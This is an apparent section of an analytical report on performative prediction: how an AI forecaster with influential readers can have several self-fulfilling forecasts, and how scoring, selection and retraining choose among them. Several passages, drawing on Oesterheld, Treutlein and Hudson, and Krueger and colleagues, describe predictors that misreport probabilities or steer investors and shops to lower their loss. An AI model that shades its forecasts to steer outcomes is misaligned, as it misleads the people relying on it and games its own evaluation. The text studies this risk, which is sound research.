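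A predictor with a detailed model of investors could instead work out how they would react to a figure it has never announced. It might do this well, and people do something similar when they guess how a friend will take bad news. But training on results corrects only its estimate for the figure it announces. If it wrongly believes that a forecast of 0.9 would not come true, it will not give that forecast, so training will never correct the mistake.

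## Estimate how far the predictor's influence reaches

The founder's oracle can sink or save her company because her investors read its answer and act on it. Most forecasters have a smaller and more sceptical audience, so their reaction curves are flatter. If the curve is flat enough, only one forecast would come true, and the predictor has nothing to choose between. Judging a particular predictor therefore requires a rough estimate of its reach (the share of the people affecting an outcome who see the forecast and respond to it) and of how strongly those people respond.

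### A model of readers who respond

Suppose that a new payment card catches on with a probability equal to the share of shops that accept it, and that shops want to accept it only if they expect it to catch on. A share *r* of the shops respond to a public forecast *p* of the card's success. The rest ignore the forecast, and half of them accept the card.

A shop that responds is more likely to accept the card when the forecast is higher. How much more likely depends on a number *k*, the sharpness of the response. With *k* = 10, a responding shop accepts the card half the time after a forecast of 0.5, 73 per cent of the time after 0.6 and 88 per cent of the time after 0.7. Adding the two groups of shops gives the reaction curve:

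*g*(*p*) = (1 − *r*)/2 + *r*/(1 + exp(−*k*(*p* − 1/2))).

The forecast 0.5 is always self-consistent, because it leads half of each group to accept the card. Whether there are others depends on how steep *g* is. A single shop's S-shaped response is steepest in the middle, where its slope is *k*/4. Only a share *r* of shops respond, so the steepest slope of *g* is *rk*/4. If that is below 1, 0.5 is the only self-consistent forecast.

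If *rk*/4 is above 1, the curve rises above the diagonal just to the right of 0.5. At *p* = 1 it is below the diagonal, because some shops still refuse the card, so it must cross the diagonal in between. It crosses only once there because it bends downwards everywhere to the right of 0.5. The left side mirrors the right, so there are three answers, counting 0.5. The table shows what happens as reach grows, with *k* fixed at 10.

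| Reach *r* | Steepest slope *rk*/4 | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.38, 0.5, 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.06, 0.5, 0.94 |

Where there are three self-fulfilling forecasts, the outer two are stable and 0.5 is unstable. Increasing the forecaster's reach from 40 to 45 per cent of the shops opens a gap of about 25 percentage points between the outer two, so a forecaster with a slowly growing audience could acquire a real choice of futures rather suddenly. Reach also limits how far apart those futures can be. With *r* = 0.6, the card's chance of success stays between 0.2 and 0.8 whatever the forecaster announces.

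### What a track record adds

Readers who doubt a forecaster discount its forecasts. Suppose each responding shop starts from its own estimate of 0.5 and moves only a fraction *w* of the way towards the announced figure. The distance *p* − 1/2 in the formula then shrinks to *w*(*p* − 1/2), which is equivalent to reducing the sharpness from *k* to *wk*. With a reach of 0.6 and *k* = 10, a second self-fulfilling forecast appears only if *w* is greater than 2/3.

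A good track record gives readers a reason to discount forecasts less. If the effective sharpness doubles from 10 to 20, the reach needed for more than one answer falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A forecaster with a reach of 0.3, whose only answer was 0.5, could then also give 0.37 or 0.63. At a sharpness of 4 or less, there is only one answer, even if every shop responds.

A predictor may therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. People trust a predictor more when it has been accurate, and their trust makes the curve steeper, which can create more self-consistent forecasts. That trust may come from accuracy on other subjects. Shopkeepers may follow a system's forecast for the card because it has predicted rainfall and inflation well for years, even though that record is no evidence of how the system affects shopkeepers.

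Trust in a forecaster is also partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two forecasters know equally much about the card, but 90% of shops follow the first, with a sharpness of 10, and none follow the second. The first can accurately forecast 0.94 for this card and many similar ones, with an average loss of 0.23 nats. If the second worked alone, its only accurate forecast would be 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 nats. Someone who compared their records would conclude that the first forecaster knew more, and would have a reason to keep trusting it. If the shops had trusted the second from the start, the records would be reversed.

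However, readers' trust doesn't make every forecast accurate. If the first forecaster announced 0.7, the card would succeed about 84 per cent of the time, and the forecaster's record would suffer. To keep a good record, it has to find a forecast that becomes accurate when readers trust it.

### How accurate AI forecasters have become

AI systems have recently come close to the best human forecasters in predicting public events. The usual human benchmark is the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues selected for their forecasting records. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still more accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model. The institute expected AI to match them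 in late 2026.

Parity came a little sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores on an index where an infallible forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50-50 gets 50. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems 68.8, both far below 100, while ordinary people score 62.8.

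The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions. As a team, the ten best bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 below them in the first months of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 by summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

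Others think these results overstate how well the AI systems forecast. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly hard questions could be settled from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever measured. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. This matters for a predictor's reach because a reader who already knows the market price gains little by following a system that adds nothing to it. But most people who ask a chatbot a question probably haven't looked up a price.

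These scores come largely from questions whose answers the forecasts barely affect, such as Metaculus's question about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A predictor that allows for its own influence must answer the harder question of what would happen if it announced 0.9. Blogger Scott Alexander discusses questions of this kind in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A conditional forecast gives the chance of event B if event A happens, and a causal forecast gives the difference A makes to the chance of B. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these forecasts.

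Grading causal forecasts is as hard as estimating a reaction curve. Alexander reports that the institute's researchers are working around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Until such tests show otherwise, the evidence supports trusting AI forecasts more strongly than it supports the idea that AI systems can foresee the effects of that trust.

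### How many people ask, and how many follow

Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cite a Pew survey in which 49 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. According to the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34 per cent of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 15 per cent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29 per cent use them for health information at least monthly. The biggest increases in the use of AI for health information are among people aged 45 and over and first-time users, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*.

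Voters consult them too. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll before the American midterm elections, found that 21 per cent of adults said they had used, or planned to use, AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue.

These shares are upper limits on *r* for a single system, because people spread their questions over several companies' chatbots and most of them are probably asking for information, not forecasts. Even if one predictor had a reach of 0.21, the card model would need a sharpness above 19 for the predictor to have more than one self-fulfilling forecast to choose from. At that sharpness, a responding shop would accept the card 87 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.6, which seems a lot of deference to a modest forecast.

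The model understates how much a small audience matters when a majority decides the outcome. In an otherwise tied election, a candidate wins by two points if 21 per cent of voters lean 55 to 45 towards them and the rest split evenly. A forecast that moved this group slightly could therefore change the result. But it isn't obvious which way a forecast moves voters, since hearing that their candidate is well ahead may bring some supporters out to vote and keep others at home.

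Reach is much greater for private decisions. If someone asks a chatbot whether they are likely to see a doctor this month, the only person who affects the outcome is also the only reader, so *r* is close to 1. Sharpness then only has to exceed 4 for several answers to be self-fulfilling. Demski's man who often did what the machine predicted is in this position. A chatbot whose answers have little effect on national politics could still have a choice of self-fulfilling forecasts in many conversations.

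How strongly people respond to forecasts is a separate question from how many ask for them, and measuring it takes experiments like the one on song downloads. The response to bare numbers may often be weak. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, expects AI systems to supply those explanations, which would presumably make readers follow their forecasts more closely.

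Alexander finds politicians hard to convince, but says that people working on AI safety readily take forecasts seriously and could soon use automated ones in decisions on policy and grants. Forecasters have done badly on this subject, though. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months. A small audience like this can considerably affect the outcomes it controls, such as which research projects get funded.

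### Rivals, contrarians and stubborn facts

A rival forecaster weakens the first one's influence on its readers, provided the rival sticks to its own forecast. For example, the forecaster with a reach of 0.9 and a sharpness of 10 can give 0.06 or 0.94. If shops average its figure with a rival's fixed forecast of 0.5, the effective sharpness halves to 5 and those two forecasts move to about 0.25 and 0.75. With two such rivals, 0.5 is the only self-fulfilling forecast left.

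But a rival that tries to be accurate won't stay at 0.5. Suppose the first forecaster announces 0.94 and keeps to it. Shops respond to the average of the two forecasts, 0.72, and the card succeeds 86 per cent of the time. The rival revises its forecast to 0.86, the chance of success rises to 0.93, and soon both forecasters announce 0.94. Competition between accurate forecasters therefore doesn't restore independence, and neither does a crowd of forecasters who copy one market price. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason.

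Contrarian readers limit a forecaster more dependably. In the model, each shop that does the opposite of what the forecast suggests cancels one that follows it, if both respond equally sharply. If 60 per cent of shops follow the forecast and 25 per cent do the opposite, the curve is the same as for a reach of 0.35, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

The result also depends on the people who ignore the forecast, half of whom accept the card in the model. If the card is so convenient that 90 per cent of them accept it, a forecaster with a reach of 0.6 has only one self-consistent forecast, about 0.95, and the gloomy forecast of 0.24 would no longer come true. Similarly, a bank with plenty of cash and calm depositors could survive a bad forecast that would ruin a weaker one.

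Some outcomes, such as the comet's return, are beyond any audience's influence. An audience can influence others only for a while. A trusted tip can raise a company's share price for weeks, but it has little effect on the company's sales, and the price is likely to fall back when the company publishes its accounts.

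## Check whether training or scoring picks the forecast

A forecaster with enough influence may have several self-fulfilling forecasts available, and premise 3 is that something determines which one it gives. In the laboratory story, the score determines this because the model outputs the forecast with the lowest loss. Whether training produces such a model depends on how engineers use the results that follow its forecasts. They might try many systems and keep the one with the best score, retrain a single system after each result to match what happened, or train a system only on past cases, which its forecasts never influenced. The founder's oracle behaves differently in each case.

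### What each forecast would score

If the oracle announces *p*, the startup succeeds with probability *g*(*p*), so the average loss is

*L*(*p*) = −*g*(*p*) ln *p* − (1 − *g*(*p*)) ln(1 − *p*).

The table gives this loss for the startup curve from Heitzig.

| Announced probability *p* | Resulting probability *g*(*p*) | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
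| 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.636 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| 0.99 | 0.948 | 0.249 |

The two stable forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, have the same loss, but a forecast of about 0.975 has the lowest. It is not self-consistent, since the startup then succeeds only 94.4 per cent of the time. Announcing 0.975 instead of 0.9 makes the forecast about three points too high, but it also encourages investors and so makes success more certain, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Similarly, 0.021 has a lower loss than 0.1 because it makes failure more certain.

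The slope of the loss separates the two effects:

*L*′(*p*) = (*p* − *g*(*p*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − *g*′(*p*) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The first term measures the forecast's error and is zero at every self-consistent forecast. The second measures influence by multiplying the effect of a higher forecast on the startup's chances by the loss after a success minus the loss after a failure. At 0.9 the error term is zero and the influence term is 0.79 × (−2.20), or about −1.75, so the loss falls as the forecast rises past 0.9. A self-consistent forecast can have the lowest loss only if the curve is flat there or the forecast is 0.5, where the two losses are equal.

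### Keeping the system with the best score

Suppose engineers build many versions of the oracle, have each make forecasts for a separate set of startups, and keep the version with the lowest average loss. Each version's forecasts affect the results it is scored on, so this procedure rewards influence as well as accuracy. Given enough startups, it will keep a version that announces about 0.975. This happens even if nobody intends it and the winning version doesn't model its own effect on investors.

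The result depends on how many startups each version is scored on. The gap in loss between 0.9 and 0.975 is about 0.09 nats, but the loss on any one startup varies a lot, so each version needs roughly 500 startups before the gap reaches twice its margin of random error. At that point the engineers would usually reject the honest 0.9, but their choice between 0.975 and 0.021 would still be largely luck, with about a two in three chance of keeping the slightly better 0.975. They would need about 11,000 startups for each version to tell those two apart reliably. So this kind of selection pushes strongly towards extreme forecasts and only weakly towards one future or the other. The push towards one future would be stronger if the curve were less symmetrical.

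The result also depends on investors reading each version's own forecast. If the engineers publish only one version's forecasts and silently score the others on the same startups, the silent versions can't influence the outcomes. Suppose the published forecast is 0.1, and nine in ten of the startups fail as a result. A silent version that says 0.9 then has an average loss of 2.08. A silent version gets the lowest loss by forecasting 0.1, the success rate that the published forecast produced.

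Companies could easily compare forecasts in a way that rewards influence. If a firm gives different versions of a forecasting product to different customers and keeps the version with the best record, it scores each version partly on what customers did with the forecasts. Readers who drop forecasters with poor records do the same less formally.

### Why an honest forecast need not score best

The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best on average by reporting its true probability. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked what happens to this guarantee when the forecast affects the event. They assume a forecaster that knows the reaction curve and maximizes its expected score.

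The guarantee fails even when premise 2 is false and there is only one self-consistent forecast. Take an event whose chance is 0.3 + 0.5*p* after a forecast of *p*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with a loss of 0.673. A forecast of 0.824 leads to a chance of 0.712 and a loss of 0.638. The forecaster does better by overstating the chance by eleven points because this makes the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an example exists for every strictly proper scoring rule. They also prove that if the reaction curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the chance that a self-consistent forecast scores best is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

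A model seeking the best score would usually give a forecast that is not self-consistent, contrary to the laboratory story's assumption that it would pick among self-consistent ones. An operator could catch such a model by comparing its forecasts with the results, since startups given 0.975 would succeed about three percentage points less often than forecast. That check would not catch a model that chose among self-consistent forecasts.

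The steepness of the reaction curve and the choice of penalty limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. With the logarithmic loss, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most about 0.22 times the curve's steepest slope. With the squared penalty used in Brier scores, it is at most 0.5 times that slope. In the founder's case, the squared penalty is lowest for forecasts of 0 and 1, which tie at an average of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. An oracle that minimized the squared penalty would therefore announce certain failure or certain success, and would be wrong one time in twenty.

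In simulations with the squared penalty and five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 response rules at random and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them (the rest took too long to compute). The average distance between the forecast probabilities and those that resulted from making the forecast was 0.10, with a wide spread. The response rules were simple linear ones, so this figure is a rough guide to the size of the problem and weak evidence about any real audience.

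One possible remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how steep the reaction curve can be. Under the rule they construct, the penalty for a small error grows exponentially along the probability scale, which makes the rule hard to use. If the curve's slope is at most 1 and the forecast must be within five points of the truth, such a rule penalizes a small error near two thirds about 28 times as heavily as the same error near one half. For an accuracy of one point, the ratio is about 17 million, so a program trained under that rule would have almost no incentive to be accurate near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with this guarantee has a version of the same defect.

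The remedy also doesn't remove the choice of future. Among several self-consistent forecasts, a strictly proper rule always gives the best score to the highest or the lowest. The exponential rule would favour 0.9 for the founder, and its mirror image, which penalises errors near 0 most, would favour 0.1. Whoever wrote the rule would have decided, perhaps without knowing it, whether the oracle encouraged or discouraged the founder's investors.

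With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee even accuracy. Suppose the startup could fail, survive or boom. Many different forecasts would then score equally well if they were accurate, and these forecasts form a curve. A forecaster can move along the curve, misreporting slightly in a direction that brings only a small penalty and happens to move investors towards a better-scoring result. No scoring rule penalizes every such misreport enough to prevent it. Since most interesting questions have more than two outcomes, changing the penalty alone could not make a score-maximizing predictor report accurately.

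### Retraining on the results

Those results all concern a forecaster that maximizes its score. But the usual training procedure treats the recorded result as fixed when it calculates how to adjust the predictor's settings, and doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed that result.

Retraining keeps the formula's error term and drops its influence term. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as placing a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome. A gradient is the direction in which training moves the settings, and a stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity, here the outcome, as constant when calculating the gradient. Since the error term is zero only where *g*(*p*) = *p*, retraining can settle only at a self-consistent forecast.

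For the founder, retraining from 0.4 lowers the forecast to 0.1, and retraining from 0.85 raises it to 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, but retraining stops there even though nearby forecasts, 0.021 and 0.975 respectively, would have a lower loss.

Retraining in small steps can also reach a stable forecast where full corrections do not. The forecasts for the road in the first section alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 if retraining replaces each one with the latest result. If each retraining moves the forecast only a tenth of the way towards the result, the forecast goes from 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.76, and on towards 0.5. With small enough steps, a self-consistent forecast is stable if the slope of the curve there is below 1, however steeply the curve falls.

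Treutlein and Hudson consider retrained predictors safer than score-maximizing ones because retrained predictors make accurate forecasts that people can base decisions on, and because the choice among self-consistent forecasts depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure rather than being optimized for anything. Treutlein and Hudson still think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence. They also warn that a predictor trained this way may learn some other objective, which shows up only on questions unlike those it was trained on.

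### A case where retraining picks the worse score

The main dispute under the laboratory story was about the difference between retraining and maximizing a score. One reader doubted that training would find the best-scoring self-consistent forecast and offered a counterexample, simplified here. An event has a 0.45 chance of happening if the forecast is below 0.7, and a 0.99 chance otherwise. Both 0.45 and 0.99 are self-consistent. Their losses are 0.688 and 0.056, so the score strongly favours 0.99. If a predictor starts at 0.5, the event happens 45 per cent of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.45, where it stays. To reach 0.99 it would have to announce 0.7 or more, and none of the results it sees would push its forecast that high.

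The reader's own version used a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program asks the oracle whether the program itself has more than a 30 per cent chance of producing a 1. If the answer is "yes", the program produces a 1 nine times in ten. If the answer is "no", it always produces a 0. Either answer is correct once given, but only "no" makes the output perfectly predictable. Suppose the oracle starts by randomly answering "yes" half the time. The program then produces a 1 in 45 per cent of trials, which is above the 30 per cent threshold, so "yes" is correct and training moves the oracle 1 per cent of the way towards it. Eventually the oracle always says "yes", and the loss on the program's output is 0.325, whereas always saying "no" would have made it zero.

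A defender of the story replied that a capable model would contain its own procedure for finding self-consistent forecasts. Since training shapes everything inside the model to reduce the loss, the defender argued, it would also shape this procedure to select forecasts that score well. Training can shape such a procedure, but in retraining the only signal that reaches it depends on how well the forecast matched the result that followed. If the procedure picks 0.45 and the event happens 45 per cent of the time, that signal is zero on average.

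The story's writer eventually reached a similar conclusion. Suppose a model produces forecast A 70 per cent of the time and forecast B 30 per cent of the time, and whichever it produces comes true. The record then contains A and B in the same shares the model already produces. Training on that record would not change those shares, even if B were much easier to predict in detail. It would only improve the model's description of each future. The writer still expected the shares to drift over time towards whatever the learning method's inductive bias favours, probably simpler forecasts.

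Another reader made the same distinction between training methods. A method that tries many random settings and keeps the best performer would produce the effect in the story, but one that improves a single program by small local steps would not necessarily do so.

### How retraining can still lean one way

Premise 4 requires only that retraining favour one kind of outcome over another, and retraining can do that even though it doesn't favour the lower loss. The founder's oracle ends at a 0.1 chance of success from any starting point below 0.8. If most startups resemble hers, and an oracle with no record starts near the 0.4 chance that Heitzig supposes for a startup without a forecast, its forecasts will lead most of them to fail. This result doesn't depend on how people phrase the question, whereas the result of always giving the lowest figure does. An oracle asked for the chance of failure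 starts at 0.6 and climbs to 0.9, which is the same as a 0.1 chance of success.

Chance makes the lean stronger. Each startup either succeeds or fails, so a forecast retrained on the results fluctuates around its resting point. Suppose the oracle moves 1 per cent of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. Near 0.9, the forecast typically varies by about five percentage points either way, and the pull back from 0.85 is tiny because the curve there is less than half a point above the diagonal. On a rough calculation, an oracle that starts at 0.9 will drift below 0.8 after a few thousand startups and then slide to 0.1. It would practically never climb back to 0.8 by chance.

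Over a long run, noisy retraining favours whichever self-consistent forecast is hardest to leave. In this example it favours failure, although 0.1 and 0.9 have exactly the same loss. A different audience would give a different result, so an engineer who wants to know which forecast retraining favours has to study how the readers respond.

A predictor may also learn things from its readers that don't hold for other people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study predictions that affect both the people in the training sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population of possible users. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. A predictor retrained on loyal users could then look accurate but fail with everyone else. They prove limits on how large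 the error can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find that retraining on samples already distorted by earlier predictions can tighten these limits.

### Training only on the past

When a predictor learns only from old records, its training favours neither accounting for its own influence nor ignoring it. Something else, such as the inductive bias of the learning method, must determine which forecast it gives. The same is true of the share-price model that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

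Several ways of answering the founder fit the old records equally well. Suppose similar startups in the past, which had no oracle advising them, succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

A model that ignores its influence forecasts 0.40. A model that looks ahead follows the same steps as the oracle that kept revising its forecast. It forecasts 0.31 after working out one round of reaction, 0.23 after two, and 0.1 if it continues until the forecast stops changing. Hubinger and colleagues mention limited look-ahead as one way a model might handle the problem. Another is to assume a distribution of possible forecasts and average over their effects. If the model treats every forecast from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it forecasts 0.46, and her chance of success becomes 0.37.

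None of these models compares one future with another, yet all of them lead her toward failure or near-failure. The look-ahead models start from the past success rate and can only move down. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this kind of approximation is necessarily dangerous, but they worry because nobody knows what the model would assume about its own forecasts. They worry more about a model that searches for a self-fulfilling forecast. Such a model could also fit the old records.

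Treutlein and Hudson describe a hopeful possibility for the same situation. A model trained on history might learn both to understand the world accurately and to make its forecasts match that understanding. When its answer would influence the outcome, it would adjust the forecast to fit its beliefs, then update its beliefs to account for the new forecast, repeating this until the two agreed. This resembles retraining, but it happens within the model's reasoning, and it too can stop only at a self-consistent forecast. The model may never have learned to steer events towards predictable outcomes, because doing so gave no advantage on the historical data, but avoiding it gave no advantage either.

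### How credit for influence gets back in

Engineers who avoid score-based selection in one part of a system may still introduce it in another. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in small experiments that tested whether a learning program would change its own future data to make its task easier.

In one test, a program must guess two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round, so it can give up some accuracy now to gain more later. With ordinary training by small steps, the program almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now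 often learned to make the distorted guess, although the measure of success was the same. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

The learning method was also a cause in another test, where a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point, and the researchers had set it to count only immediate rewards. With Q-learning, a common method that records the average reward following each action, the program still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so cooperative moves mostly came just after other cooperative moves, and Q-learning credited them with the points those earlier moves had earned.

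Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment so that one program's sacrifice benefited the next program to arrive. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, except in some cases with small populations. It did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved the accuracy of recommendations sooner but also sped up changes in the readers' interests and the mix of readers. The extra change appeared only in programs with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate programs could not exploit the opportunity.

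Rotation would do little to help the founder. In these tests the benefit comes a round later, so rotation can pass it to another program. An oracle benefits from a self-fulfilling forecast in the same round, when the forecast is scored, so it keeps the benefit even if it is then moved to a different founder.

Reinforcement learning can also reward influence. If the founder's oracle tries 0.95 on some startups and 0.9 on others, and investors read both, the average loss is 0.249 for 0.95 and 0.325 for 0.9, so training would favor 0.95 even though it is less honest. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this kind of training, or a table of each forecast's average score, leads to the best-scoring forecast rather than a self-consistent one. They add that a search over training settings that judges each by its total score would do the same.

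Engineers now train forecasting systems this way. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model with 35 billion parameters on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. The model learned to search more selectively, making 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. Its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, fell by 31 per cent. Traders can't react to practice forecasts that stay inside the training environment, so the reward measures only foresight. If a company continued the same training on forecasts it had published, the reward would also depend on how those forecasts affected the events.

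In such a record, influence could easily be mistaken for skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly faced an AI's predictions of their behaviour. The predictions followed a fixed policy that never learned from the participants. Their accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the task because people changed their behaviour, in ways that depended on which policy they faced. The participants' own estimate of the AI's accuracy hardly moved, averaging 57.6 per cent. An engineer who compared the policies only by final accuracy would have credited the predictor with an improvement that came entirely from the participants.

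## Check whether simplicity picks the forecast

Neither retraining on results nor training on old records rewards one self-consistent forecast over another. The choice between them then most likely comes from the learning method's inductive bias, its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If that bias favours simplicity, as the laboratory story's writer came to expect, and simpler forecasts tend to describe one kind of future, premise 4 could still hold.

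### Why the easier future gains nothing

The writer withdrew the argument because of the model that gives forecast A 70 per cent of the time and forecast B the rest. Suppose the details of each future cost that model 3 nats of loss in A and only 1 nat in B. Its average loss is

0.61 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.01 nats,

where 0.61 is the loss from not knowing which future will come (−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3).

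If the model gave B 40 per cent of the time, outcomes would shift to match and the loss would fall to 2.87. Engineers who kept the best-scoring of many versions would therefore get more B. But retraining uses a record in which 70 of every 100 cases are A. Against that record, a model that gives A 60 per cent of the time has a loss of 3.03, slightly worse than before, so retraining doesn't change the shares.

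The writer added that the shares might drift, probably towards A. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) works out the mathematics for models that train only on their own output. If A's share is 70 per cent and each round of retraining uses 100 cases, the number of A's in the next round is like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. One round typically moves A's share by about five points either way, and ten rounds by about 14. Eventually a round contains only A's or only B's, and the other future never returns. This takes about 120 rounds on average, or over a million if each round has a million cases. Only A is left in 70 per cent of runs, and only B in 30 per cent.

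So the writer's guess is right about most runs, but A's share averaged over all runs stays at 70 per cent. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves the same for a much wider class of outcomes. Each run collapses to a single outcome determined by chance, while the average over all runs stays constant.

A lean requires a push in the same direction every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated retraining as a random walk, and *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) separates the walk's random steps from the steady shift that a biased learning method adds. The table gives A's average share, in per cent, with and without such a push.

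| What happens in each round | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model retrains on its own results | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The model also exaggerates its likelier answer | 70 | 74 | 93 | over 99 | over 99 |
| A new model starts with a slight leaning to B | 70 | 65 | 51 | 39 | 27 |
| One case in ten comes from outside | 70 | 67 | 58 | 50 | 44 |

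The exaggeration in the second row comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. A temperature below 1 makes likely answers even more likely. At 0.8, odds of 7 to 3 become about 2.9 to 1, and the next round starts from those odds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that low temperatures remove rare events from the text a model generates, and that such biases tend to grow over successive rounds. A low temperature favours whichever forecast is already most likely, however complicated it is.

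The third row is closest to the drift the writer had in mind. Each new model starts with a leaning equivalent to ten cases, eight of them B, then learns from 100 cases its predecessor produced. The data outweigh the leaning ten to one, yet A's share falls towards the 20 per cent that the leaning alone would give. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trace this result to Griffiths and Kalish, who proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges to their prior, meaning what they believed before seeing any data. According to *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), psychologists use such chains to uncover people's prior beliefs.

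The drift depends on discarding the old records. If one model keeps every earlier case alongside the new ones, its leaning counts only once, and A's average share falls from 70 to 65 per cent and stays there. Cases from people who never saw the forecasts can also override the leaning. In the last row, 40 per cent of these outside cases are A. Borkar shows that if a model has no leaning of its own, even a tiny supply of outside cases eventually brings its average to their share of A.

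### What ten bits are worth

One way to make "simpler" exact is to count the bits in a computer program. If a computer runs random bits as a program, a particular program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2^−*L*. A program that is ten bits shorter than another, a difference of barely more than one typed character, is therefore 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that weights patterns in roughly this way. No computer can run it exactly, but it shows how strong a simplicity prior can be. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the predictor critically.

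Enough data can outweigh a simplicity prior. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a trade-off between a model's length and how well it compresses the data. If a complicated model is 100 bits longer than a simple one but saves 0.05 bits per case, the simple model gives the shorter total description up to 2,000 cases, and the complicated one does after that.

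When two models fit the data equally well, more cases don't favor either one. The share-price model's history fits both rules for handling its own influence equally well, so a ten-bit difference between the rules keeps its full weight however much history the model is trained on. For the model with the 70/30 record, a rule of always giving B would contradict thousands of recorded A's, and its shortness would not make up for that. The odds of 1,000 to 1 therefore apply where the data don't distinguish between the rules, and simplicity has much less influence once a model has a record of its own.

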